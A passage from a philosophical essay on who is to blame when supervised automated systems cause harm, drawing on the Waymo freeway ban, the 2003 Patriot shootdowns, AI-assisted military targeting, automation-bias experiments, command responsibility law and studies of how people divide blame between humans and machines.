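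Waymo also had warnings. It had paused freeway rides in May 2026, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It later resumed the rides. How much blame it deserves depends on how good its reasons were for thinking it had solved the problem, but it could not claim that the November incursion was unforeseeable. In its favour, Waymo did try to fix the fault, and nobody had been hurt.

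Waymo's best defence is its overall record. According to Potter, it claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If its cars are also that much safer on freeways, the ban could lead to more injuries, because some passengers will travel in cars driven by people instead. But a company with a good overall record is still responsible for a known fault that it could fix, and it should stop the kind of driving affected until the fault is fixed.

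To get the ban lifted, Waymo must prove to the DMV that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. An agent in Michigan or the Philippines could not provide this proof or make the necessary changes, so it makes sense for the DMV to demand both from the company. The DMV is making Waymo answer for its past conduct and fulfill its duty to prevent future harm. These are two of the kinds of responsibility that do not depend on finding a culprit.

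### What legal responsibility can add

Some of these laws do little more than decide who pays. Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer compensates victims when a car crashes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany's rule for keepers also serves mainly to compensate victims, who may otherwise wait years for the money.

Other rules do more, because they give people new duties. When a swimming pool hires a lifeguard, the lifeguard takes on a responsibility to watch the swimmers that visitors don't have. If a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is reading a magazine, we can blame the lifeguard for more than breaking a contract. Similarly, a licensed operator who has agreed to detect problems with driverless cars, and then doesn't bother, has done something morally wrong. The law has helped to fill a gap here by assigning the job to somebody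 in advance.

This works only if the person can do the job, and an agent supervising 80 cars cannot. A good law therefore places the duty on whoever can change the number of staff, the software or the routes, which is usually the company. That leaves open how to divide the blame within the company, or between it and its suppliers.

Rules about information can also take away excuses. In California, a notice of noncompliance carries no penalty for the manufacturer by itself, but it records a particular fault. If a company receives forty notices because its cars drove into construction zones, its managers cannot later claim they did not know about the problem.

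## Weapon operators and military commanders

Armies divide the supervision of weapons much as robotaxi companies divide the supervision of vehicles. Operators may be able to stop a single attack, while commanders set the limits for all attacks. A robotaxi can usually stop and wait for advice when its software cannot determine what to do, but a weapon crew that waits may die if the threat is real.

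### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot's radar detects objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to take part in every step, so the Army used automatic mode against them. (Hawley is a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.)

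In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), says the crew had about one minute to decide.

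The crew had a minute to decide, far longer than Vasquez had when she looked up in Tempe. They could have held their fire, and the inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. So the crew had causal power, but they lacked a good reason to think the machine was wrong. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the aircraft's crew knew nothing about. The battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had also learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

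US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and punished nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, few of which the crew could have changed. For example, the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The people who chose those criteria had much more time to decide than the crew did.

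The Army then tried to add a second check before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The Patriot missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

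The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different mistake, citing Central Command's summary. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident after hearing one another's reports. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters for blame because if the director deliberately ordered a launch, we can ask how reasonable it was to misjudge the target, but a director who thought the order only prepared the launchers did not know it would make them fire.

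The official reactions were inconsistent too. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report, adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures but its public summary gave no details. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley thinks the reprimand would have been unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training is a good excuse for trusting the system, but not for any violations of procedure they committed.

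### Why the crews' trust was misplaced

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements in total by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft.

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one per 20,000, but friendly flights were so much more common than enemy missiles that 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. Of the eleven targets, only the Tornado was identified as an anti-radiation missile. Nobody can expect a crew to work out such odds in a minute with a missile apparently approaching. The people who wrote the operating rules could have made at least a rough estimate beforehand, since they knew that the coalition would fly far more aircraft than Iraq would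 fire missiles.

A series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify what it detected, but operators' training did not include this information. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and had unsuccessfully urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. After the shootdowns, an Army board called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The general who asked for Hawley's assessment described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

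The crews controlled whether to fire, but the Army had left them in a poor position to make that decision. On this evidence, the Army's designers, trainers and commanders deserve more blame than the crews. The classification problem had been building for years, though, and it is hard to say which of those three groups deserves the most.

Taking the decision to fire away from the crews was also risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for it. Fortunately, the units faced no more missiles after the order.

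The US Navy has since had a similar accident. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American aircraft carrier and narrowly missed a second jet. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, but also a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Approving targets that software proposes

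People reviewing a list of proposed targets usually face no approaching missile, so the time they have depends largely on how many targets commanders want to attack.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the military knew that roughly one in ten marks was wrong.

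The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They interpret later press reports as showing that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

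If +972 is right, the reviewers had the authority to reject a target but could not use it well, because a glance to confirm that the target is a man would not reveal that he is a civilian with the same name as a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was the commanders' choice of threshold. Commanders who accept a threshold at which one mark in ten is wrong should expect about 100 mistakes among 1,000 marked people, although they cannot know which ones. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for whether to blame the reviewers, but less for whether to blame the commanders, who would have set either the pace of the reviews or the standard of evidence.

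American forces have also used AI to speed up targeting. The Maven Smart System helps identify targets from images and other data. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 one Army corps used it to match the performance of a unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people where the earlier unit had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short period.

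That speed makes staffing important, though it does not show that anyone reviewed the targets carelessly. If 20 people each spend a 12-hour shift only reviewing targets, they have 240 hours a day in total, which is about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets or 3 minutes per target for 5,000. A commander who demands five times as many targets from the same staff reduces the reviewers' control over each strike, even if the rules still require their approval.

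### An experiment on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they could change their answer after receiving advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

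Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer on an AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those who knew somewhat more and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how willing people were to defer to the AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

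The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues distinguished good advice from bad. In 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They concentrated on the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in the practice rounds.

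Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust was a far more common mistake than excessive trust. Judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include every easy round in which the AI gave correct advice and the participant kept their answer. Many of those participants would already have been right, so they had nothing to change.

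The cadets earned a little course credit and nobody's life was at risk, so the rates would probably differ in a war. But if military training helps people resist bad advice, then automation bias can be changed and doesn't excuse everybody. An army can also make it worse, as the US Army apparently did when it trained Patriot crews to trust the system. If even well-prepared people accept about one wrong recommendation in twelve, an army should expect its reviewers to miss some errors. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer severely for an occasional mistake, unless the reviewer hadn't checked the recommendation.

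Teaching operators to distrust machines would not be enough either. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What command responsibility requires

Commanders can be criminally liable for attacks they neither ordered nor saw. Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that holds superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies it to military commanders on roughly these conditions:

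1. The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

In a case about the Čelebići prison camp, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained that effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient. The tribunal also asked whether the commander had "reason to know" of the crimes, which meant having information that should have prompted further inquiry. The ICC's "should have known" standard is stricter because it can require commanders to seek out such information.

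The third condition depends on what the commander could do in practice. In 2018, the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

Much of this doctrine would fit a commander of autonomous weapons. A commander can usually withdraw a weapon, and test results or earlier mistakes can show that it is likely to attack the wrong people. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, which the law does not recognize in a machine. If a weapon attacks a crowded market and no human subordinate committed a crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however careless he was.

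Having an operator only partly closes the responsibility gap. If an operator knowingly approves an attack on civilians, there is a crime for which a negligent commander may also be liable. If the software leads the operator to mistake the civilians for soldiers, there may be no crime. A commander who could have prevented the attack may be equally careless in both cases, but command responsibility works better when the operator acts knowingly than when the operator is honestly mistaken.

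Governments could extend the doctrine to cover anything a machine does that would be a crime if a soldier did it, but this could label a commander a war criminal for carelessness even though nobody intended a crime. A separate, lesser offence of failing to control a weapon would avoid this and describe more accurately what the commander did wrong.

### Reckless deployment

A prosecutor could also charge a commander directly for sending the weapon out. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes one bus in three for a troop carrier. Its commander knows this but sends it to a road that buses use, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The commander was reckless, having consciously taken a serious and unjustified risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them.

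Whether this is a war crime depends on the court. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a consequence, such as a death, or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have generally taken this to exclude recklessness. The crime of attacking civilians also requires that the accused intentionally directed the attack at them, and this commander was aiming at troop carriers.

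The Yugoslavia tribunal took a broader view when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully". Under that standard, the commander who risked hitting the bus might well be guilty. Some lawyers argue that the ICC could reach the same result for certain crimes, such as "wilful killing", because its treaty allows exceptions to the general rule in Article 30.

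The case for including recklessness is stronger for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A soldier with a rifle usually has to aim at somebody, but a person who releases a weapon that finds its own targets may never have a particular victim in mind. If the law covers only intended attacks, many of the worst decisions about these weapons will go unpunished. However, every commander takes risks with civilian lives, often with poor information, and a court reviewing a disaster may mistake a reasonable risk for recklessness. That is a good reason to define recklessness narrowly and to judge commanders by what they knew at the time, but it doesn't excuse a commander who knew of the danger from test results.

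Large numbers make the legal line harder to draw. If each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong people, a commander who orders one strike can reasonably expect it not to. Over 100 independent strikes, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63 percent, and over 1,000 it is above 99.99 percent. Like the carmaker with 500,000 cars on the road, a commander who orders all 1,000 knows that some will almost certainly go wrong. Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, so it is unclear whether they would count this as knowledge. Morally, the commander must be able to justify the expected deaths from the whole campaign.

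Even if the ICC cannot convict a reckless commander, national law may allow punishment. American military law, for instance, punishes dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough. That charge may seem mild for killing a bus full of people, but it means a commander can be legally responsible without being guilty of a war crime. A commander can also be to blame even if no law applies.

### Himmelreich's argument about control

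In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that commanders can be morally responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He thinks the usual argument for a responsibility gap, which Sparrow made famous, wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. The commander decides whether to deploy the weapon, even if the weapon picks the target. He sees this as a step towards showing that superiors in general can be responsible because they are in command.

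The way we judge ordinary commanders supports him. A colonel who orders an attack on a village does not fire the rifles, and any of the soldiers might disobey, but we still think the colonel had control over whether the attack took place. If the soldiers' ability to choose for themselves doesn't remove the colonel's control, it is hard to see why a weapon's much simpler choices would remove a commander's.

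One could object that this kind of control is too easy to have. The factory could have refused to build the weapon, and the defence minister could have refused to buy it, so by this standard they also controlled whether it did harm. Himmelreich can accept that they had control, because control is only one condition for responsibility. The minister may have had no reason to expect the attack, or may have taken every reasonable step to prevent it.

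A more serious objection is that Sparrow's officer controlled whether there would be an air attack, but not whether the aircraft would bomb surrendering soldiers. The officer could have ruled that out only by giving up the lawful attacks as well. It seems harsh to say that people control a mistake when they can avoid it only by doing nothing.

But commanders usually have more options than this. Suppose a weapon that targets military trucks wrongly attacks one in every 200 civilian trucks it encounters. If a commander sends it for two hours to a road with ten civilian trucks an hour, it will encounter 20 of them and make an expected 0.1 wrongful attacks. If the commander sends it for ten hours to a road with 40 an hour, it will encounter 400 and make an expected 2. The commander can't improve the software but can reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks by a factor of 20 by choosing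 the road and the hours, much as a handler in Baker's analogy shortens a dog's leash.

The objection is strongest when the weapon's mistakes are unrelated to anything the commander can restrict. If the weapon attacks surrendering soldiers for reasons that no test revealed, the commander controls the mission but lacks the knowledge to use that control to prevent the attack. Himmelreich's argument shows that commanders can meet the control condition, but whether they are to blame will often depend on what they knew, or should have found out, about how the weapon fails.

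### What current policies require

In 2012 the Defense Science Board remarked that humans supervise all machines to some degree. This was true of the Patriot batteries in 2003, when people sat at the consoles, at battalion headquarters and at higher commands. But the Board had found in its 2005 report on Patriot that the system operated largely automatically, and had called for more operator involvement and control. A policy therefore has to specify what supervisors must be able to do.

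American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. These requirements sensibly cover managers as well as operators, but they don't specify who must exercise judgement over what, so "appropriate" could mean approving every strike or only the mission.

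Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for keeping that phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Flexible wording can be justified, since there is less time to deliberate when a ship is under missile attack than when an aircraft is looking for trucks. But Hawley's account of Patriot gives a reason to worry about it. The system had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and in his experience people considered it met if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

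The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack, if an operator supervises them. Patriot seems to fit that description well. The exemption is reasonable if the operators can recognise a false alarm, but risky if they are there mainly to satisfy the rule.

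International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

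Until then, countries must apply the general law of war, along with any promises they have made voluntarily. One such promise addresses the failures behind the Patriot shootdowns. As Kahn and colleagues note, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration by October 2024 that urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is right to give states this duty, because operators can't be expected to discover on their own which mistakes a system tends to make.

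### Who controls what

Nyholm considers military commanders responsible because they set a robot's goals and can stop using it. Military supervisors might control three separate things: a single strike, the limits of a mission, and the decision to field the weapon at all.

| Role | A single strike | The mission's limits | The decision to field the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of an automatic defence system | Some, if they have time and a reason to doubt the machine | Usually none | None |
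| Reviewer of proposed targets | Yes, with enough time and independent information | Usually none | None |
| Field commander | Only if someone consults them before the strike | Yes | Can often keep it out of their own operation |
| Senior commanders and defence officials | Rarely | Set the general rules | Yes |

An operator deserves blame for a single mistaken strike if they could have recognised the mistake and stopped the strike. By this standard, a reviewer who has 14 minutes and access to the original intelligence, but approves a target without looking at that intelligence, is seriously to blame. On the published evidence, the operators who fired on the Tornado are not seriously to blame, although they could have held their fire.

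People who argue that there is a responsibility gap underestimate the role of field commanders more than anyone else's. Commanders often can't stop a strike in progress, but they choose the area, the hours and the permitted targets, and these choices can matter more than any last-second intervention. They are to blame if they send a weapon somewhere it is likely to attack the wrong people when a safer plan would have worked.

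Commanders can set good limits on a weapon's use only if they know how it fails. Senior officials control the tests and decide who sees the results. If they field a weapon without disclosing its known errors, much of the blame for a badly planned mission shifts from the commander to them. A field commander who receives a new weapon with no information about its errors should still ask for it, and should keep the weapon away from civilians until an answer arrives.

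## Several supervisors for one machine, and who gets the blame

Identifying everyone who supervised a machine does not always settle who is to blame for the harm it did. The philosopher Roos de Jong raised this objection to Nyholm in 2020. De Jong agrees with Nyholm that automated cars do not act independently of people, but points out that each of his five questions can lead to a different person, and these people may have no connection to one another.

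Nyholm admitted that it is hard to divide responsibility between a car's owner and a manufacturer that still updates the car. De Jong describes this as two collaborations, one between the owner and the car and one between the programmers and the car. The owner and the programmers are not on the same team, and their interests may conflict. De Jong thinks Nyholm should also have admitted that such cases can leave a responsibility gap.

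### A crash with four supervisors

Suppose a self-driving van is delivering groceries. It turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. Four parties had some power over it:

| Party | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant in the van | Stop the van with a button | The shelves block the view to the right |
| Monitoring contractor | Watch the side cameras of every van and report problems | Cannot stop a van |
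| Software company | Update how the vans turn | Sees no video and relies on reports |
| Supermarket | Set the destinations and delivery times, or withdraw the vans | Knows little about how the vans drive |

The attendant could stop the van, the contractor could observe it best, the software company understood how it worked, and the supermarket set its goal. So each of the four is an answer to one of Nyholm's questions.

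The details may still make it easy to assign blame. If the contractor had reported six near misses with cyclists and the software company never opened the reports, the software company is plainly to blame. But suppose the contract required reports only of collisions, and everybody did their job as they understood it before the van hit the cyclist. The software company took the lack of reports to mean that there were no problems. The attendant assumed that somebody watching the cameras would send a warning, and the supermarket assumed that the firms it had hired were talking to each other.

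Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a bad result that none of them individually caused or intended. De Jong's objection is strongest in cases like this one. But the supermarket signed the contracts and could have asked who would act on a near miss. The contractor's staff could have made a phone call after the third near miss, whatever their contract required. A lack of communication between supervisors is often somebody's mistake, though it may be a small one compared with the injury.

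The supervisors' lack of collaboration also matters less than de Jong suggests. If one driver parks illegally and hides a pedestrian crossing, and another speeds through it and hits a child, both are responsible for the injury even if they have never met. Collaboration would make each responsible for the other's part too, as a getaway driver is responsible for a bank robbery. Because the supervisors were not collaborating, the van's attendant is responsible only for what the attendant did or failed to do.

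### Making the company answer for everything

One way to avoid these puzzles is to decide in advance that one party will answer for whatever the machine does. Danaher considers this in his paper on the retribution gap. Senior managers at a company like Google would be responsible for the robots they release, much as commanders are for their troops. (This would be stricter than the legal doctrine of command responsibility.) Danaher thinks the rule might make companies more careful, for example by giving them a reason to build in an off switch. It might also be fairer to punish managers who had known the rule from the start. But he sees three problems:

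1. The blame could exceed what anyone deserves. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing. A more lenient rule would avoid such verdicts, but might again leave nobody to punish.
2. Companies might stop developing useful machines, including cars that would reduce deaths on the road.
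3. Some robots may come from scattered networks of developers with no clear hierarchy, and so no senior managers to hold responsible.

De Jong thinks undeserved blame and missing hierarchies are problems for Nyholm too. Undeserved blame seems the more serious problem. Announcing a rule in advance can make it fair to require a company to pay, but it can't make managers guilty of something they could not have foreseen. By 2015, Volvo, Google and Mercedes had promised to accept full responsibility for any collision that one of their autonomous cars caused. They could sincerely promise to pay without admitting they would have done anything wrong.

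The worry about innovation doesn't affect what the managers deserve, and neither does Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's worry about heavy liability. The lack of a hierarchy is not yet much of a problem for robotaxis and weapons, because companies and armies have people who can withdraw the machines. It would be harder to find the right person if someone installed free driving software, written by two hundred volunteers, in an old car. But whoever installed it also made a decision, and would bear a lot of responsibility.

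### Whether shares of blame must add up

If no single party can take all the blame, we might blame everybody a little. De Jong worries that these small amounts may not add up to the blame the harm warrants, and Danaher has the same worry about large teams of makers.

Legal shares of fault must add up to 100 percent, as the Benavides jury's 67 and 33 did, because they divide a single loss. Moral blame doesn't work like this. In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people are involved. If two people, each unaware of the other, put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink, neither is less to blame because of the other, and a judge would not halve their sentences.

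In a harder case, each poisoner adds only half a lethal dose, so the victim dies only because both did it. Zimmerman thinks each is still as responsible as a lone poisoner. Others who also deny that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided think each is somewhat less responsible, having contributed less to the death, though perhaps just as blameworthy. On both views, each poisoner's responsibility depends on what that poisoner did and knew, so it would be the same if the other half of the dose had got into the drink by accident.

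Returning to the van, suppose that the software company ignored the reports and that the attendant, who in this version had a clear view, was asleep. Either of them could have saved the cyclist. The company's neglect doesn't make it any less careless to fall asleep at work, and the sleeping attendant doesn't excuse the company. With several supervisors, then, there can be more blame in total than with one. (Kiener makes a similar point about the duty to answer for a harm.)

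De Jong's worry is more convincing when every mistake is tiny. If forty engineers each made one understandable slip, none of them deserves much blame, and there was never a large amount of blame to divide among them. But we would severely blame a single driver who made forty comparable slips, so by Himmelreich's test there may be a responsibility gap.

Part of the difference is justified, because a driver who makes forty slips in one trip has had many chances to notice that something is wrong, and none of the engineers had those chances. But a manager who watched the slips accumulate did have them, so we should look for such a manager before concluding that there is a responsibility gap.

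### Not knowing who is to blame

Long chains of people also make it easy to pass the blame along. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how this could happen with drone swarms used in disaster relief. The designers can say they built only an early framework, the quality testers can say the system met every requirement, the managers can say they relied on experts, and the operators can say the system acted autonomously. Longo considers the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody in the chain can rightfully be blamed.

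That doesn't follow, because people can offer bad excuses. If a drone overlooks a child, it isn't enough for the testers to say that the drone met every requirement. Somebody set those requirements, and may have had no good reason for leaving out children.

De Jong's argument has a similar weakness, since the difficulty of dividing responsibility doesn't show that there is a gap. Suppose the contractor claims that it warned the software company about the near misses, the software company denies receiving any warning, and the relevant log is missing. Assume also that the message can't have got lost. If the contractor sent the warning, the software company should have acted on it, and if not, the contractor should have sent one. At least one of them is therefore to blame, even though we don't know which.

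The two situations also need different remedies. Better records would settle the dispute over the warning, but they can't identify a culprit if everybody took due care. Longo suggests a table listing the duties of engineers, operators, commanders and the organisation, along with the records that would show whether each had fulfilled them. With such a table, the contractor and the software company could have known who had to act on near misses, which could even have prevented the crash.

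The cyclist may not notice the difference, because nobody accepts the blame in either situation. When it is hard to work out who is to blame, people may blame whoever is easiest to find.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine's reputation. When a complicated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, despite having had only limited control.

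One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to "human error".

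Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had left the operators to guess at the most important fact. Early news coverage contained little about either.

Safety rules can create a crumple zone before anything has gone wrong. Elish makes this point about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but no certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together. So if the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

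Operators don't always absorb the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician delivered another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could have learned that something was wrong only from patients who reported pain. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Soon after the Tempe crash, for instance, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, two months before the NTSB's preliminary report described the problems with Uber's software.

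### Whom people blame in experiments

News stories are weak evidence of a general tendency, because a writer can always choose the accidents that fit. Awad and Levine (2020) tested the idea more systematically in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked Americans to read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. The backup driver's job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. In the main scenarios a pedestrian died, and participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, participants also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings in their analysis.

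Sometimes only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. Participants then blamed the backup driver far more, and it made little difference whether this was a person or a machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene. When a person and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, people blamed the person more:

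| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. The same, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Participants rated the human more harshly than the machine in all five studies, but by widely varying amounts. In the largest and most representative sample, the difference was less than 3 points, with the machine rated at about 66. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers whenever a driver was also at fault. Such a small difference does little to support this, and the Benavides jury was not lenient when it added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

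In a more troubling comparison within study 2, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when a fully automated car hit the pedestrian, but only 59.5 when a machine made the same mistake with a human backup driver in the car. ("The machine" meant either the car or the company that made it.) People seem to have shifted some of the machine's blame to the human, as if there were a fixed amount to divide. A more innocent explanation is that a company that sells a car without a backup driver has left out a safeguard and so deserves more blame. But nothing in the stories suggested that the human made the machine's own mistake less serious.

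In these stories, the backup driver could have swerved into the next lane and killed nobody. The studies therefore show how people divide blame between a human and a machine that both failed, not whether they blame humans who had no control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* is much closer to what Elish describes. It argues that people should consider how hard it is for a driver to take over immediately when the automation fails.

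### What newer studies add

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people can attract blame by working with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes four studies with 1,801 people. When a team's decision had a morally bad outcome, participants held a human team member more responsible if their teammate was an AI rather than another human. This is surprising because earlier research had found that people readily blame an AI when they can.

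*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital program that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only watched and could intervene, but much less responsible if the program ran without the nurse's supervision. So people care whether an operator had any control, but perhaps not how much.

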